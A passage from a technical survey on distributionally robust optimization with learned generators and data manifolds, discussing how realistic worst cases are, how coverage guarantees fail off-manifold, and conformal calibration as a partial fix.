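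So the realism of GAS-DRO's worst cases comes from the generator. A network with a limited architecture, trained on real data and adjusted only in its last few steps, probably cannot learn to produce 90% electricity records and 10% nonsense. Relying on this limitation may work well in practice, but it conflicts with Wen and Yang's analysis of expressive power. They show that a generator that can come within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every possible test distribution adds at most $L\Gamma$ to the error in the worst-case loss, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A more flexible generator makes $\Gamma$ smaller, but it also makes the absurd mixtures easier to represent, and the constraint does not exclude them.

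The experiments do not show which effect is stronger. Widening the diffusion network from half to full size reduced the average error from 0.0178 to 0.0163 and the worst error from 0.0608 to 0.0509, so more flexibility helped at these sizes. A more direct test would be to measure how often the adversarial generator produces implausible records as its size and budget grow.

### Learning the manifold and losing coverage

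All these methods learn the shape of the data from the same sample whose limitations DRO is supposed to correct. If the training data contain no steeply slanted 5s, GDRO has none to reweight, MWDRO's encoder has not learned to respond to the slant, and a generator will rarely produce one.

The new scanner whose faint band moves every image off the old manifold is an even clearer case. A sufficiently accurate estimate of that manifold would exclude all of the new images, even though an ordinary Wasserstein ball with a radius equal to the band's size would include them. A set that follows the old data more closely therefore gives less protection against changes that create a new kind of data.

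The coverage guarantee fails for a similar reason, even without a change in distribution. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a circle of radius 1 and the estimated manifold is a circle of radius 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between the uniform distributions on the two circles is 0.01. But if the adversary can choose only distributions on the estimated circle, the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set however large the set's radius is, just as a continuous distribution lies outside every KL ball around a finite sample.

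Adding a margin for the error could restore the bound. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, adding $0.01L$ to the worst-case value would be enough, provided the radius covers the rest of the distance. Wen and Yang's $L\Gamma$ is a margin of this kind. But a developer does not know the 0.01 or the $\Gamma$, and estimating them well would take either much more data or a better model of the manifold, which one should then use instead.

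GAS-DRO's proof for score-based models also excludes data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, because it assumes that the data have a smooth density over the whole input space. The KL divergence from data on such a manifold to any generator with a smooth density is infinite. The bound can therefore apply only to data with some spread in every direction, and the constant $C$ may grow large as that spread shrinks.

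Using separate data can remove part of the circularity. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) learns the shape of its ambiguity set from one sample and calibrates the set on another. In its first experiment, which had a single numerical outcome, each sample contained 500 observations. Because the second sample isn't used to choose the shape, a poor choice makes the set larger than necessary but does not invalidate the calibration. The same split could work for a learned manifold if the calibrated set also allowed some distance from the manifold. The set would still cover only new data from the same source as the calibration sample, so images from the new scanner would need their own calibration sample.
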